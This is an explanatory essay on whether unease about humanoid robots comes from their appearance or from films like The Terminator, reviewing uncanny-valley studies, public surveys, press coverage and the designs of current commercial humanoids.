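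These studies couldn't have found much of a valley, because almost no robot in the data scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness, and a third of the ratings were for NAO, a small and obviously mechanical humanoid. The bottom of Mori's valley, if it exists, lies at a higher level of human likeness than these robots reached. Half of the samples had 21 people or fewer, and most consisted of students or university staff. Mori's prediction about movement got little support, since moving robots seemed more human than still ones but no more likable, and movement didn't change the shape of the curve. However, only 19 of the 131 ratings were of still robots, so that test was weak.

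The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. The first mostly covers near-human faces, many of them computer-generated, while the second covers robots that are clearly machines. Together they give decent support to the claim that androids can disturb people by their looks, but almost none to the claim that a head, arms and legs are enough to make a robot disturbing. On Mori's own graph, such a robot belongs before the uncanny valley, where people's response is still positive.

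In a doctoral thesis, however, Ratajczyk analysed more than 220,000 YouTube comments about robots and found that sentiment became more negative as the robots became more humanlike. The relationship between facial features and eeriness was not linear. People who comment on robot videos choose what to watch and often write to amuse one another, so their comments are a poor guide to how they would feel in a room with the robot. But the comments do record reactions outside the laboratory, where people are free to bring up any film.

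Eeriness also does not reliably make people distrust a machine. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust in robots, avatars and other artificial agents. Many found that the effect reduced trust, while others found no significant effect. Some never produced an uncanny reaction, so they couldn't test its effect on trust. Most of the 53 used still images or imaginary situations, and most asked people how much they trusted the agent instead of watching whether they relied on it. Reported trust and actual reliance can differ. In a study by Kulms and Kopp that the review describes, people reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but whether they took its advice depended on how good the advice was.

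### A model of surprise

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, tried to derive the valley from the way people's expectations meet what they see. In their model, a viewer expects robots to cluster around one level of human likeness and people around another. On seeing a face, the viewer works out how likely it is to belong to each category, and how surprising it would be as a member of each. Affinity is high when the face is unsurprising:

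A(y) = p(robot | y) × ln p(y | robot) + p(human | y) × ln p(y | human)

Here y is how human the face looks. The first factor in each product is the probability that the face belongs to the category. The second is the logarithm of how probable such a face is within the category, so it is lower for more surprising faces. The researchers illustrate the model with a typical robot at 0 and a typical human at 10. With their settings, affinity is about −2.2 at 0, −3.8 at 6 and −1.5 at 10, though only the order of these numbers matters. The face at 6 has the lowest affinity because it is unusual both as a robot and as a human. The model therefore produces a valley without any term for death, disease or feelings.

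A second version of the model adds movement. In this version, affinity falls when a face looks human but moves like a machine, or the reverse, so the model covers mismatches between appearance and movement as well as doubt about which category a face belongs to.

The researchers then tested the model with 33 adults aged 18 to 39. Each trial began with a picture of a robot, either fairly sharp or heavily blurred, to make the participant's idea of a robot more or less precise. After seven seconds, the participant saw a blend of robot and human faces, also fairly sharp or heavily blurred, and rated how familiar it felt.

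Familiarity dropped for the in-between faces, as Mori would have expected. Blurring the face people were judging raised its familiarity rating and made the drop shallower. The effect was strong (F = 53.2, where F is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the leftover variation, and a value near 1 means no effect). Seeing a sharp picture of a robot beforehand also raised familiarity, but much less clearly (F = 4.5, p = 0.034). The model had predicted that a vague idea of robots would help people accept the in-between faces, but the experiment didn't support this.

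Blur may have worked simply by hiding flaws in the blended images. Familiarity is also different from eeriness. The researchers recruited only people without strong psychological resistance to humanoid robots, which makes sense for a design study but excludes the people whose fear most needs explaining.

Stories could matter in this model by shaping the viewer's idea of a typical robot. Few people have met many robots, so that idea may come from films. If it does, films help determine which real robots look strange. Seeing many film robots, whether heroes or killers, could even make mechanical humanoids more familiar and so more comfortable to look at. That would fit the surveys in which people who had seen more robot films had better attitudes toward robots. But Honda and colleagues didn't measure film viewing, and Banks found little connection between the film robots people remembered and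 their idea of a robot.

### Viewers who have seen other films, or none

The clearest way to separate the effect of a robot's look from the effect of stories would be to test subjects who have never heard a robot story, such as monkeys and babies. Diel and MacDorman cite studies that report the uncanny valley in infants and in nonhuman primates, and Gray and Wegner accept the monkey result as evidence that the effect doesn't always depend on seeing a mind in the face.

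These studies generally record where the animal or baby looks, and for how long. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman warn that looking away doesn't show what a viewer feels, because a viewer may also avoid a picture that is ugly or dull. In studies that let adults end an encounter, boredom was a more important reason for ending it than being unnerved. The monkeys may have noticed that something was wrong with a face without finding it eerie.

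People also dislike distorted or artificial-looking animals, which stories about robot uprisings can't easily account for. In the 2022 meta-analysis, all 18 results from animal pictures were significant, with an average effect of 1.94, nearly double the overall figure.

Comparing countries is another way to test whether stories cause the unease. A popular version of the story explanation is that Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, while American children grew up with the Terminator. If these stories made the difference, the Japanese should be less afraid of robots than Americans.

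Robertson agrees that the Japanese public has mostly viewed robots very positively since the 1920s, but the history doesn't fit the popular account well. The fascination began in 1924 with a Tokyo production of *R.U.R.*, which is not a friendly robot story. Astro Boy arrived about a quarter of a century later, and Japanese science fiction has evil robots too. Robertson also describes real robots as symbols of Japan's advanced technology and as ambassadors for companies such as Honda, which gives people reasons to like them that are unrelated to fiction.

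The contrast between Japanese and American attitudes is also less clear than is often assumed. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared the responses of 467 people from seven countries to the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS). The Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype implies. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative. About half of the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they were hardly typical of their countries. Even so, the American result is not what one would expect if *The Terminator* had made Americans afraid of robots.

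Two years later Karl MacDorman, Sandosh Vasudevan and Chin-Chang Ho compared staff at a Japanese university and an American one, using questionnaires and tests that infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words and pictures. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots and associated weapons more strongly with robots. *The Terminator* was a hit in many countries, so the shared association with weapons could come from shared films, but it could equally come from news about military machines.

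Japan doesn't seem to be immune to the uncanny valley either. Mori grew up there and thought of it before anyone had built an android. Honda and colleagues found the drop in familiarity in an experiment run by the University of Tokyo. Robertson counted only 246 Japanese articles on the valley between 2010 and 2020, against roughly 10,000 in English, and calls it largely a preoccupation of English-speaking scholars. That is a fair description of academic interest, but article counts don't measure how many people feel the unease.

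These comparisons between countries can't settle where the unease comes from, because religion, industry, government policy and the age of the population all vary along with the films. They do show that a public's fear of robots doesn't depend simply on whether its stories about them are friendly or violent.

### How both explanations can be true

Appearance probably matters for some robots and stories for others. An android with almost lifelike skin and a delayed smile can disturb someone who has never seen a robot film, and at least three of the accounts above explain why. A humanoid robot with a blank visor has neither fault. If someone is afraid of it while it stands still in a shop, their beliefs about what it might do explain the fear better than its look does. Those beliefs may come from films, the news, or noticing that the robot is heavy and made of metal.

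Both causes can also act on the same person. Suppose a museum visitor meets an android and feels uneasy almost at once. Robertson mentions research by Ishiguro's group in which observers needed only two seconds to realise that a slightly moving figure was an android. The visitor may not know what is wrong with the face, since people are generally better at noticing that a face is odd than at saying why. Asked for a reason, the visitor compares the android to *The Terminator*, the most familiar story they know about machines that look like people. The film has provided a reason for unease that the visitor would have felt anyway. It may also have added a fear that the machine will attack, which an eerie face doesn't suggest by itself.

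If that happens often, surveys that ask people why robots frighten them will overstate the influence of films. None of the studies described here has tested this directly. A researcher could test it by showing people androids, asking how uneasy they feel and why, and checking whether those who mention a film are more uneasy than those who don't.

But stories can sometimes change the feeling itself. The visitors in Linz who found Telenoid less eerie had read their page of fiction before they met it, so they weren't using the story to explain a reaction they had already had.

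## How do the public, the press and campaigners use these films?

People who mention *The Terminator* when talking about robots may be afraid of them, but they may also be joking or using the film as shorthand for a kind of machine. Researchers have looked for such references in survey answers, interviews and newspapers. They found many mentions of robots, but far fewer mentions of films than one might expect.

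### What comes to mind

In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans to describe AI in one word (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). The largest group, 36.7%, thought of robots or androids. Another 20.4% thought of existing technology, such as computers or speech recognition, and 11.0% thought of future technology, often naming a fictional machine such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000. Pintér says 11% referred to science fiction, but not everyone in the future-technology group did, so the real figure is probably lower. Only 6.6% chose a worrying word, such as "evil", "creepy" or "surveillance".

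The same people then saw a list of images and picked those they associated with AI in entertainment. They picked helpful robots most often (647 times), followed by killer robots (527).

The answers from other countries are similar. When Poles were asked for examples of AI, they most often mentioned a humanoid robot, an advanced computer and a self-driving car, according to *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people in the UK how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those 14 named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question contained its title, and two named *The Terminator*. Few people named *The Terminator* in the American survey by Brewer and colleagues either.

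According to Pintér, when Brondi and colleagues collected young Italians' associations with the word "robot", "film" was only the eighth most common. More participants wrote "Isaac Asimov" (6.2%), the writer who tried to end stories of robot revolt, than "science fiction". The participants were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit. The researchers also did not ask where the associations came from, so all these counts could miss the influence of films. A person who pictures a metal figure with glowing eyes may have got the image from a film without thinking of the film.

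Interviews can sometimes reveal where people's ideas of robots come from. Soljacic, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022), in *Robots in healthcare as envisioned by care professionals*, asked 32 people, mostly doctors, social workers and chaplains, to describe a robot. Some described C-3PO or Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon series *The Jetsons*. One imagined a robot with eyes, ears, a nose and arms, and attributed this to growing up with 1950s films. Others based their descriptions on machines they had encountered, most often robot vacuum cleaners, and one described a machine in a shop that scanned and crushed empty bottles.

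These starting points led to different expectations. C-3PO and Rosie can hold a conversation and get on with people, while a vacuum cleaner does one job and has no social skills. The researchers warn that anyone who expects the greeting robots now in some shops to be like Rosie will be disappointed or deceived.

Both fictional robots these professionals named are friendly. However, the interviews were about caregiving, and participants had already filled in a list of 26 activities a robot might help with, so they were unlikely to think of the Terminator. The same people might well have named different robots if the interviews had been about weapons.

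### Which stories worry people

Cave and colleagues also tested whether people knew the ideas behind the stories by showing respondents eight statements about what AI might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears. The full survey had 1,078 respondents, weighted to represent the UK population. The table gives shortened versions of five statements.

| AI might… | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
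|---|---|---|---|---|
| make us over-reliant on machines and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| suit us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |

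The third statement is the closest to the plot of *The Terminator*, and nearly half the respondents found it concerning. But it doesn't mention robots or violence, and people could as easily have heard it from a newspaper or a physicist as from a film. Slightly more people were worried about being replaced, or about others preferring machines to them. Čapek's play covers the fear of being replaced, but most killer-robot films don't cover either fear.

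Respondents were also uneasy about some of the hopes. The researchers meant "the perfect friend", always there to listen, to appeal to people, yet 30% were concerned about it and only 11% were excited. The survey can't show whether stories had made them suspicious. They may have thought about what a perfect artificial friend would do to their other friendships.

### Films in the newspapers

Cave and colleagues point out that British tabloids often illustrate even harmless news about AI with the Terminator. But the researchers were surprised to find that the idea of machines overtaking people was less well known in the lower social grades, the tabloids' traditional readers, where 39% had heard of it, than in the higher ones, where 47% had. This is weak evidence against the pictures having spread the idea, because social grade is only a rough guide to what people read.

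In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to read each one and mark its tone and any hopes or fears in it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years.

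The newspaper also tags its articles with keywords. "Science fiction" was linked to AI in every period, most strongly in the early 1990s. Pintér suggests that the success of *Terminator 2* in 1991 was the reason. That is possible, but Fast and Horvitz don't give a cause. The newspaper was also publishing less and less about AI, with a low point in 1995, so a few articles about films could have made the link look strong. Pintér also describes a separate study by Zhai and colleagues of almost forty years of media coverage, which found that films were most prominent in the 1990s, after games such as chess and before commercial products.

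Despite the peak, AI in fiction became a more common theme in the *New York Times* over the thirty years, by another of Fast and Horvitz's measures. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI also grew, to more than three times its 1980s level. This fear was still a rare theme, with 231 mentions in the whole period, and the researchers counted a mention even if only one of the three readers saw it. The readers' instructions may have reinforced the connection with films, because the researchers' examples of losing control were "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios".

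The growing fear may have come from real concerns rather than fiction. Some of the articles reported on computer scientists debating limits on their own research, or on public warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Even if a journalist had illustrated one of these articles with a picture of the Terminator, the worry would still have come from the people quoted.

Critics of such pictures say that they are everywhere. To check this, Melanie Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues (2025) examined 818 pictures printed with articles about AI in six national German newspapers and magazines. Some were from 2019 and the rest from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People were by far the most common subject, at 44% of everything pictured in the first period and 45% in the second. They were usually the scientists, managers or artists the article was about. The share of robots fell from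 16% to 7%, though nearly all of the later ones were humanoid.

Those percentages slightly understate how often readers saw a robot, because one picture can show several things. Still, robots appeared in at most about 23% of the pictures in 2019 and 10% in the later period. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT gave newspapers something else to show. They also found that most of the robots accompanied articles on robotics-related subjects, where a robot is a reasonable choice.

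Humanoid robots are a familiar way to illustrate AI, but they are much less common in the serious German press than critics suppose. This may not hold for tabloids, television or the internet, which the study left out. An automated analysis of pictures from the website AI Topics found that robots were the most common type of image between 2015 and 2019. CAIS's *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, titled "Everything, but hardly any science fiction", covers the text of articles from a wider range of German outlets between 2018 and 2021, including the twenty with the largest print audiences.

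### "Killer robots" as a slogan

Campaigners against autonomous weapons deliberately chose to call them "killer robots", a phrase that sounds like something from a film. Human Rights Watch used it in the title of a 2012 report, and a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following year. A newspaper reader who has never heard of an "autonomous weapon system" will still understand roughly what a killer robot is, though the weapons needn't look anything like a person.

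Journalists tend to bring film robots into stories about autonomous weapons. In *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, Menadue (2017) describes how new calls for a ban on these weapons set off "the usual rush of references" to *The Terminator* and *RoboCop*. Menadue thinks the references are useful because a story lets people consider a new and technical subject in human terms, much as teachers and writers use *Blade Runner* to ask what makes someone human. Menadue cites research from 2016 in which the Terminator's image helped engage people with policy on autonomous weapons, and the fiction seemed to keep discussion on the real issues.

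The British survey suggests why campaigners might want help from these films. Of the respondents, 30% had heard that AI might provide smarter weapons, while 44% had heard that computers might become more powerful than us. Yet more people thought the smarter weapons were likely than the more powerful computers. Campaigners can use a well-known story like *The Terminator* to draw attention to these weapons.

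However, the film depicts a different danger from the one campaigners are warning about. Skynet sends the Terminator on its own initiative, whereas a government would send a real autonomous weapon. The practical objections to such weapons are that their software might mistake a civilian for a soldier, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when it does. Someone who thinks the campaign is trying to prevent a machine uprising can dismiss it as far-fetched without considering either objection. Cave and colleagues similarly worry that "gun-toting killer robots" may distract the public from other problems with AI, such as biased algorithms.

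Young and Carpenter's survey gives neither side much support, since the phrase "killer robots" had no measurable effect on people's opposition to the weapons. But Menadue's argument is mainly about getting people to pay attention in the first place, which the survey couldn't test because everyone in it had already agreed to answer questions about weapons. The survey also couldn't show how the phrase affects diplomats and officers, whose agreement a treaty would need.

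### A distraction or an alibi?

According to Pintér, Isabella Hermann (2023) argues that audiences should treat these stories as metaphors about people and societies. In Hermann's view, film-makers choose humanoid robots and machines that become conscious because they make good drama. She argues that people who take the stories as forecasts get a false idea of what AI can do. They also overlook the companies and governments that build and use it, and so pay less attention to mass surveillance, biased systems and the exploitation of workers.

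Jenny Kitzinger (2010) interviewed scientists and policy-makers, analysed documents and media coverage, and concluded that experts use science fiction as an excuse. When the public worries about a technology, experts can blame films instead of discussing the risk. Kitzinger also noticed that experts assume dark stories mislead ordinary people, but readily say that hopeful ones inspire scientists. This double standard makes the experts' own view of the future seem factual and everyone else's seem fictional.

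Some experts link press coverage and public ideas of AI to films. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* reports interviews with 18 people in Britain and Canada who use AI to study health. Most complained of hype, and one described a culture of reporting AI as though "it's from the films". In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert said the words "artificial intelligence" bring the Terminator to mind, and almost all the interviewees thought superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) belonged more to fiction than to reality.

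The first complaint may be fair, since newspapers can exaggerate what a medical system does. The second is closer to an excuse. A film about a danger is not evidence for or against that danger being real, so experts who think superintelligence unlikely need to give a technical reason rather than dismiss it as science fiction.

Hermann's argument depends on people taking the films literally. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, complain that scholars often assume this without asking anyone. They mention an article on how popular culture influences public attitudes to cloning that involved no research with the public. Their own focus groups had 133 participants, about 45 of whom they later interviewed by telephone. Most of the groups discussed nanotechnology as well as stem cells and genetically modified crops.

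Participants named more than 40 books and films and used many of them as shorthand. *Frankenstein*, which came up in about half of the groups, could stand for arrogant scientists or for tampering with nature. One woman said she imagined cloning as like Frankenstein making a new person, and that it frightened her. Another took the fear less seriously because of the story, and laughed at the phrase "Frankenstein foods" because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street.

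The groups relied on fiction most for nanotechnology, engineering on the scale of molecules. Fiction was often the first source they could think of, and sometimes the only one. Still, several participants remembered helpful machines, such as the tiny robots that heal an android in *Star Trek*. Nanotechnology is probably the best comparison for humanoid robots, because most people have no experience of either. Genetically modified crops, by contrast, had been in the news for years, so participants had other information to weigh against the stories.

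Other evidence suggests that some people do build their ideas on films. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev concluded from people's open-ended answers that killer robots in popular entertainment provide a foundation for their understanding of AI. But people don't necessarily believe the films that introduced them to AI. One participant in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a British consultation about medical AI, had first come across the idea in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and took it to be "a fantasy world".

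Nader and colleagues asked people how realistically films portray AI. Of those who rated the *Terminator* films, 35% called the portrayal realistic and 49% called it unrealistic. The researchers also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought an AI catastrophe was realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the films. A machine would destroy the world by accident while trying to improve some product.

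The survey partly supports Hermann. It compared 455 people who thought that entertainment portrays AI realistically with 175 who disagreed.

| Belief about AI | Thought entertainment realistic | Thought it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

People who trusted the films were less likely to mention jobs and surveillance, as Hermann would expect. They were somewhat more likely to believe in a takeover. The researchers report that difference as significant, but on these counts alone it could easily be due to chance. People who trusted the films were also more optimistic about AI. Among those who leaned towards either optimism or pessimism, 83% of people who trusted the films were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who thought the films unrealistic. If the films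 distract people from present harms, they may do so as much by making AI look appealing as by making it look frightening.

The survey also asked where people got their information. Those who named entertainment were more likely than others to say that AI could take jobs or watch people, but no more likely to say it could take over the world. Hermann's argument would predict the opposite. The distraction appears only among people who trust the films, not among everyone who watches them. This is only a correlation, and people who know little about AI may be more likely both to believe the films and to overlook surveillance.

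Hermann and Kitzinger therefore disagree less than it first appears. Hermann wants audiences to read robot stories as metaphors, and many of the people Hughes and Kitzinger listened to already did. A viewer who takes *The Terminator* as a forecast may miss a more ordinary danger, and so may an expert who stops listening when someone mentions the film. Someone who says a new humanoid robot reminds them of the Terminator may mean that it looks strong enough to hurt them, that they don't know who controls it, or that they dislike its face. It is useful to ask which, because a safety test might address the first worry but not the other two.

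Hughes and Kitzinger concluded that news usually matters more than fiction, especially news about who is developing a technology and why. Their participants worked to overcome a bad association from a film if they were convinced that the technology would do some good. In a British survey by Cave and colleagues, 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or the government, and one asked, "When have scientists (and computer technicians) ever listened to the public?"

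## How do the humanoid robots being built compare in appearance?

Most of the humanoid robots companies were building in 2025 and 2026 have a blank panel for a face or a very plain head. Several have cloth or soft plastic over their machinery. A smaller group of engineers makes androids and lifelike heads, mainly for conversation, exhibitions and research. Hardly any of these machines look like the Terminator's endoskeleton, and even the most lifelike can't pass for a person up close the way a replicant can.

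### The machines on show

Companies replace their models quickly, and often haven't yet shown the newest one publicly. In early December 2026 Tesla had yet to unveil the third version of its robot, Optimus. The Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026), puts the delay at eight months and reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave shareholders no date for the unveiling. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that customers will have to wait another year. The American company Figure has finished designing its Figure 04 but has been producing Figure 03. It had built 1,000 Figure 03 robots by November, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*.

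The table therefore describes versions the public has seen. The Optimus measurements come from a third-party database entry, Humanoid.Guide's *OPTIMUS V2.5*, and the Figure 03 measurements come from the investment researchers Sacra. The other measurements come from the makers.

| Robot | Height and weight | Covering | Face | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Optimus 2.5 | 176.5 cm, 55 kg | Hard panels, with machinery visible at the hips and calves | Blank dark visor | Five fingers |
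| Figure 03 | 173 cm, 61 kg | Washable cloth, with foam at some joints | Blank dark panel | Five fingers, camera in the palm |
| 1X NEO | 168 cm, 30 kg | Knitted suit over soft plastic | Two camera eyes, no mouth | Five fingers |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas (2026) | 190 cm, 90 kg | Hard shell | Flat disc with a ring of light | Human-sized, with touch sensors |
| Agility Digit | 175 cm, 65 kg | Hard shell | Two lights for eyes | Simple grippers |
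| Unitree G1 | 132 cm, 35 kg | Hard shell | Curved visor | Three fingers, as an optional extra |
| XPeng IRON | 178 cm, 70 kg (2024 version) | Soft artificial skin (2025 version) | Curved screen | Five fingers |

These robots differ far more in weight than in height. NEO, which 1X sells for the home, is as tall as many adults but weighs about as much as a ten-year-old. Atlas, which Boston Dynamics makes for factories, weighs three times as much.

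Most makers copy human hands closely, because handles, switches and tools are made for them. Hands are also among the hardest parts to build. Musk names them as one reason for the delay to Optimus, along with durability and AI. Agility's Digit avoids much of this difficulty because it mostly carries boxes in warehouses, which it can do with simple grippers.

### Cloth over metal

Figure says it replaced hard machined parts on the outside of its Figure 03 robot with soft textiles for safety, and put foam of different densities where moving parts could pinch someone. It also made the robot 9% lighter than Figure 02 and considerably less bulky so that it could move around a home more easily. Owners can remove the cloth without tools and wash it. They can also dress the robot in other clothes, including cut-resistant ones, and businesses can design uniforms for it.

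None of those reasons is about fear. The design magazine Urdesignmag goes further than the company, saying the knitwear is meant to humanise the robot so that it looks less like a cold machine and more like a person in a helmet. That may well be part of the purpose, but it is the magazine's interpretation.

A soft covering can both protect and reassure people, so the two motives are hard to separate. Foam inside a joint is almost certainly there for safety, since it is useful even if nobody sees it. 1X offers NEO's knitted suit in tan, grey and dark brown. Colour doesn't affect how much a collision hurts, so the company evidently wants the robot to suit a living room. But NEO's low weight, its soft body and the tendons that pull its joints in place of stiff gears are also safety features.

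Tesla seems to be covering up more of its robot too. In September 2026, Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) described gold-and-black images of the unreleased third version. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉安卓App曝Optimus Gen 3渲染图* (2026), says that a Tesla enthusiast found pictures of it in the company's Android app. The new robot has flexible guards where the thighs join the trunk, and matte black shells instead of shiny gold panels on its knees and shins. The website Not a Tesla App analysed the pictures and suggests that the guards keep dust out of the bearings and cover places that could pinch a person, and that the robot now looks more like a consumer product. Tesla has not confirmed these reasons, and the finished machine may look different.

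### A panel instead of a face

A dark panel on the front of a robot's head hides the cameras while letting light reach them, and it needs none of the small motors that move lips, eyelids and eyebrows. It also avoids the almost-human features that can make an android disturbing. Figure describes its robot's cameras in detail on its page but doesn't explain why the face is blank, so there is no good basis for claiming that the company was trying to avoid the uncanny valley.

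Boston Dynamics has been more open about wanting its robot to look friendly. Robert Playter, who ran the company when it introduced the electric Atlas in 2024, told *IEEE Spectrum* that the robot's round head borrowed from friendly shapes such as Pixar's desk lamp. He also wanted to give people a place to look for signs of what the robot was about to do. Agility added a head to Digit for a similar reason, with two eye-like lights that can show which way the robot is going to turn.

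A blank face can be off-putting too. Robophilosophy's *Launch of Figure 03* calls the robot's face "mask-like and unapproachable", despite its soft covering. TechRadar's *Figure 03 might be the home robot that changes everything* describes the robot folding laundry and playing with the family dog as a "still uncanny blend" of human activity and inhumanness. A more human face probably wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer was reacting to a machine that did human things without seeming human. These are two people's impressions, but they show that cloth and a visor don't reassure everyone.

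### Small bodies and strange joints

Honda introduced its walking robot ASIMO in 2000, before any of these robots existed. Honda made it about 120 cm tall so that it could reach light switches and door handles, and also because of how people would feel beside it, since its head would be level with the face of a seated adult.

Unitree's G1 is only slightly taller. A small robot needs less material and weaker motors, which helps explain why the G1 is much cheaper than most adult-sized models. It also hits the floor with less force if it falls. People may find it less threatening too, but that could be a welcome side effect of building a cheap robot. Musk addressed fear explicitly when he announced Optimus in 2021. Partly joking about robot uprisings, he said Tesla would design the robot to be weak and slow enough that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it".

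Most commercial humanoids are about as tall as adults, because their makers want them to work at adult-height shelves and benches. Many also have rounded limbs, which have fewer edges to catch on clothes or hurt someone in a collision, and which make the robot look less aggressive. It is therefore hard to tell from the shape alone whether the designer cared more about safety or appearance.

Boston Dynamics made the opposite choice with Atlas's joints, many of which can turn all the way round. In the video that introduced the electric version, the robot lay on its front, folded its legs up beside its hips and stood. It then turned its head and trunk to face the other way and walked off. Many viewers found this creepy. The company chose this design for efficiency, because a robot that can rotate its trunk can put a part on the shelf behind it without shuffling its feet round.

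Digit's knees bend backwards, as a bird's appear to, so they don't get in the way when the robot crouches close to a shelf. People seeing Digit for the first time may find its legs odd, but they are unlikely to mistake it for a person in a suit.

### The lifelike branch

Hanson Robotics, based in Hong Kong, and the British company Engineered Arts build robots designed mainly to communicate, and put most of the work into the face. Hanson's Sophia, which first appeared in 2016, has soft artificial skin and dozens of expressions. The company's founder, David Hanson, argues that people naturally communicate through faces and that a well-designed lifelike robot doesn't have to be eerie. Even so, the back of Sophia's head is a transparent shell that shows the machinery inside.

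Ameca, which Engineered Arts introduced in 2021, can raise its eyebrows or look surprised as convincingly as many androids, but its grey skin and visibly mechanical body keep people from mistaking it for a human. Its design suggests that a robot can use facial expressions to communicate without trying to deceive anyone.

The two branches have started to look more alike. In October 2025, Unitree showed the H2, a 180 cm robot that has a moulded face with eyes, a nose and lips on an otherwise mechanical body. A few weeks later, the Chinese carmaker XPeng went further with a new version of IRON. XPeng kept the screen for a face but gave the robot a flexible spine, artificial muscles and soft skin over its whole body. The robot on stage had a woman's figure and walked like a fashion model.

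Many people who saw the video thought there was a woman inside. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Tesla had presented Optimus in 2021 with the help of a dancer in a skin-tight robot costume, as Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can ‘raise the roof.’* (2022) recalls. Tesla didn't pretend that the dancer was a machine, though. XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, answered the doubters by having staff cut open the covering on one of IRON's legs in front of an audience to expose the machinery. The robot then walked again.

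In a very similar scene in *Terminator 2*, Schwarzenegger's machine cuts the skin from its forearm to convince an engineer that it is not a man, and the metal hand underneath horrifies the engineer and his wife. XPeng's audience applauded. They were at a product launch and already suspected a trick, so they welcomed the sight of metal. The demonstration ruled out a person inside the robot, but it couldn't show whether someone elsewhere was controlling it.

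### Next to the endoskeleton and the replicant

Engineers don't need to give their robots the skull and teeth of the Terminator's endoskeleton, because they aren't hiding the robots inside human bodies. Atlas can have a disc-shaped head, and Digit can have legs like a bird's. Optimus 2.5 has exposed machinery at the hips and calves, so it looks more like the endoskeleton than NEO does, but it has no skull or teeth. If the leaked pictures are accurate, its successor will show even less metal.

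The coverings also differ in purpose. The Terminator's skin hides a machine from people who would otherwise run away, while NEO's knitted suit covers a machine that everyone knows is a machine. IRON's skin falls between the two, because some viewers who saw the robot on video believed for a day or so that it was a person. But its walk and figure misled them, and its face was a screen.

The robots now on sale are very different from Blade Runner's replicants, which are made of living tissue. People can usually tell within seconds that even the most lifelike androids are machines. A robot like Figure 03 looks too mechanical for a film plot that depends on mistaking it for a human.

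Real humanoids do resemble some robots in films. The robots in *I, Robot* (2004), a film loosely based on Asimov's stories, are mass-produced household helpers, most of which later attack people. They have slim bodies and smooth pale shells, and although their faces are human, from a distance they look much like products that companies now advertise.

### Borrowing from the films

Tesla invited comparison with *I, Robot* by naming an event "We, Robot". At the event, held at a Warner Bros. studio in California on 10 October 2024, Tesla introduced its Cybercab, a driverless taxi, while Optimus robots mingled with the guests. Alex Proyas, the director of *I, Robot*, posted pictures of Tesla's taxi, van and robot next to the film's vehicles and robots, and wrote, "Hey Elon, Can I have my designs back please?"

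The likeness doesn't prove that Tesla copied the film. Proyas's designers also worked in a long tradition of smooth, pale robots, and any slim humanoid with a plain head will resemble some earlier film robot. The event's title is better evidence of the film's influence. Somebody at Tesla wanted the audience to think of *I, Robot*, and evidently wasn't very worried that they would remember its robot revolt.

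Alcon Entertainment, which produced *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), sued Musk and Tesla over a picture shown at the same event. As Musk spoke, a screen showed a man in a long coat looking over a ruined city in orange light. ABC News' *'Blade Runner 2049' producers sue Elon Musk and Tesla over AI image* quotes Musk as telling the audience, "I love Blade Runner, but I don't know if we want that future". He added that he wanted the man's coat but not the apocalypse. Alcon says the picture imitates a scene in which Ryan Gosling's character arrives in Las Vegas.

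Alcon sued Tesla, Musk and Warner Bros. Discovery, the film's distributor, later that month. Alcon said it had firmly refused Tesla's request to use images from the film. According to the complaint, Tesla then had only about five hours to change its plans and used an AI image generator to make a substitute. Fortune (2024) reported that Alcon accused the defendants of copyright infringement and false endorsement, and asked for damages and a ban on the promotional material.

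The case has since narrowed. In April 2025 the judge, George Wu, found the false endorsement claim badly deficient but refused to dismiss the direct copyright infringement claim against Tesla and Musk, MLex (2025) reported. He also told the parties to hold settlement talks. Law360's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc. et al* records that he dismissed several claims that September. According to Gizmodo, these included attempts to hold Warner Bros. Discovery responsible for Tesla's use of the picture.

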